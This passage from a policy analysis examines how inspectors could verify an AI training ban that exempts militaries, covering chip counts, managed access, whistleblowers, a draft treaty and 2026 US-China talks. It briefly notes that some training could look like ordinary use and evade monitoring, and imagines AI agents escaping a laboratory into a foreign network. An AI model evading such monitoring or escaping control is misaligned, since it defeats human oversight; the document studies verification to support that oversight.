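Without entering a closed site, inspectors can calculate the most chips the military could have by counting every chip at the factory and subtracting those they count at civilian data centres. A government could declare a ceiling for military computing, much as a state reports its submarine fuel under paragraph 14, and inspectors could compare that ceiling with their own figure.

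AI chips are easier to count than most goods because a few companies dominate their supply chain. Scher and colleagues report that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, that two or three companies dominate the special memory AI chips need, and that only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. But China is building its own supply chain, and outsiders could count the chips it produces only with China's cooperation.

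The count of chips would have to be extremely accurate. If a country had 10 million chips and inspectors could account for 99.9 percent of them, the missing 10,000 could perform 10^26 operations in under ten months. Chips sold before counting began are a larger problem. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Sales records and interviews could help trace them, but a government that wanted a secret reserve would have little reason to cooperate.

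A ceiling on military chips works better when the ban's compute threshold is high. With 5,000 H100s, the armed forces could perform about 6 × 10^25 operations in a year, which is too few for one training run of 10^26 but enough for about 60 runs of 10^24. If algorithms improved threefold a year, keeping the same capability out of reach would require lowering the ceiling to about 1,700 chips after one year and 560 after two, which few defence ministries would accept.

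Armed forces also need chips to run the models they already have. A ceiling low enough to prevent training might also shut down ordinary office tools, such as those on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform. A drafter could instead limit how many chips are connected together. A cluster of 100 H100s would take over nine months to reach 10^24 operations, and an army could own many such clusters. But technicians could quickly connect the clusters with new cables, so someone would have to keep checking the cables.

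### Managed access

Under managed access, inspectors enter a sensitive site, but the host hides whatever they do not need to see. Nuclear inspectors already handle some documents similarly. The IAEA's standard agreement lets a state keep especially sensitive design information on its own premises, where inspectors can examine it without taking a copy.

Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors monitored some of each other's former missile plants from the gates, without having to enter the factories. They could weigh and sometimes x-ray vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile. Gate checks would be less useful for AI, because a model can be sent out over a fibre-optic cable, but they could help detect new chips coming in.

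Inside a military data centre, inspectors could count covered racks and measure electricity use and traffic between chips without reading any files. Scher and colleagues point out that, with the algorithms of 2025, training required much more traffic between chips than running a finished model did. If the host installed slow cables, the chips could still summarise intelligence reports but would train a large model poorly. Inspectors would have to test the cables, but could do so without reading the reports.

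This method has two weaknesses. First, some newer kinds of training need less traffic and can look more like ordinary use, because the model spends most of its time producing answers and learns from their scores. Second, ordinary use can itself be dangerous. If a model is good at AI research, a base that trains nothing could still use it to help design the next model. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing models did not obviously have that ability, but in September 2026 Amodei wrote that AI did much of the work of building its successors.

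Chips could eventually report their own use. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop mechanisms secure enough for states that might cheat covertly. Some designs would also let an outside body switch the chips off. The Pentagon has refused to let an American supplier hold such a power over its AI, so it is very unlikely to give one to an international body.

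### Whistleblowers

People who work at a closed site can report what inspectors cannot see. A large secret project needs researchers, technicians and builders, and some of them may fear the system they are helping to make. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, probably only hundreds of whom are critical to frontier development. If many of them suddenly moved to a military base, former colleagues would notice.

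However, a broad exemption leaves a whistleblower with little to report. If the armed forces may lawfully train any model, an engineer who sees them train a very dangerous one has not seen a violation. Legislators who want to rely on whistleblowers must therefore prohibit some activities within the exempt sector, such as training above a declared ceiling or working for civilian customers.

An American engineer who revealed a classified project to foreign inspectors would probably commit a crime under current law, and a Chinese engineer could expect severe punishment for doing the same. A law could let the American engineer report the project to an American inspector with a security clearance instead. That would help enforce a domestic ban, but it would not reassure China, which would have to trust the American inspector.

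### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that believes superintelligence would probably cause human extinction. Their draft treaty, published in November 2025, contains no military exemption. It bans training runs above 10^24 operations and requires approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. Every cluster, including military ones, with more computing power than 16 H100s must be in a declared facility.

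The draft makes concessions for sensitive military sites, which may have more automated monitoring, less physical access for foreigners and stricter security during visits. Scher and colleagues accept that armies and intelligence agencies may want no monitoring at all, but say that someone must still verify that their data centres are not being used for dangerous work. If inspectors cannot get enough assurance, the chips must stay switched off, which gives a defence ministry a strong reason to cooperate.

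Other parts of the draft would be hard for a defence ministry to accept. Each government must hand over a register of the location, type and number of chips in every declared cluster, and update it at least every 90 days. The treaty's technical body must pass everything it learns, unfiltered, to the United States and China, so each would receive the other's list of AI sites, including military ones. For a run above 10^22 operations, inspectors from both countries must be present and approve it in writing, and the technical body may examine the code and data. An army could hardly train a targeting model under those conditions without revealing what it targets.

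The draft also has a gap that could become a military exemption. Its technical body may authorise larger training runs for self-driving vehicles, medical technology and "other activities deemed safe". The United States and China can each veto such a decision, but they could also agree to count some defence work as safe. Drafters could prevent this by explicitly excluding military work from the clause.

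Inspections of suspected secret sites have a more serious weakness. Any member can request one, and the host must open the site within 24 hours of approval. But approval requires consensus on a council whose first members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own base. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for this part of the draft, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's council vote to stop it. The draft could adopt that rule only with a larger council, because a council of two has no neutral members.

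A blocked inspection could lead to an attack. As a last resort, the draft lets members sabotage or bomb facilities if they have credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence. If China refused to open a base that held only weather computers, American officials might take the refusal as evidence of such an attempt. Better access to military sites would therefore protect the inspected country as well as its rivals.

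Scher and colleagues say that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to accept a halt. They also warn that their thresholds are guesses, and that further progress before a treaty took effect could make the limits too loose. The draft is most useful to legislators as an estimate of how much access inspectors would need to check a ban with no exemptions. Even that much access would leave doubts about secret sites, and a military exemption would add lawful sites that inspectors could not enter.

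### What the United States and China have said

At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for AI incidents. The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. They have announced no limits on training and no inspections.

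The White House gave no date for opening the incident channel. The Greek technology site InfoCom (2026) reports that it is also unclear which incidents would justify using it and what each side would have to disclose. If AI agents escaped from a Pentagon laboratory into a Chinese network, American officials could use the channel to explain that it was an accident. But doing so would reveal that the laboratory existed, which the announced terms do not require them to disclose.

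At the summit, Trump also rejected a slowdown. He told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that it led China by at least a year. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other", he said. That attitude is hard to reconcile with even a modest exchange of data about military computing.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions" and that humans should always be involved in military decisions. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes both his account and a more general one from Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, in which Xi said the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*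 (2026) describes the same contrast between the two presidents. According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither side has explained how the understanding on military AI would work.

The understanding concerns how armed forces use AI, so counting chips would not show whether either side is complying. An inspector would have to see how a command post makes decisions, and both armies guard that more closely than their data centres. Even then, a program that waits for an officer's approval can be almost identical to one that does not.

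Scher and colleagues suggest that the two countries could build up to a treaty in stages. A joint declaration on forbidden uses would come first, followed by secure communication channels and yearly confidential reports on the most consequential AI systems, including the location and capacity of the data centres that run them. The November understanding resembles an unwritten version of the declaration, and the incident channel is a start on secure communication. The yearly reports would be the first step to give either government information about the other's military computing, and Trump's remarks in September suggest he would refuse them.
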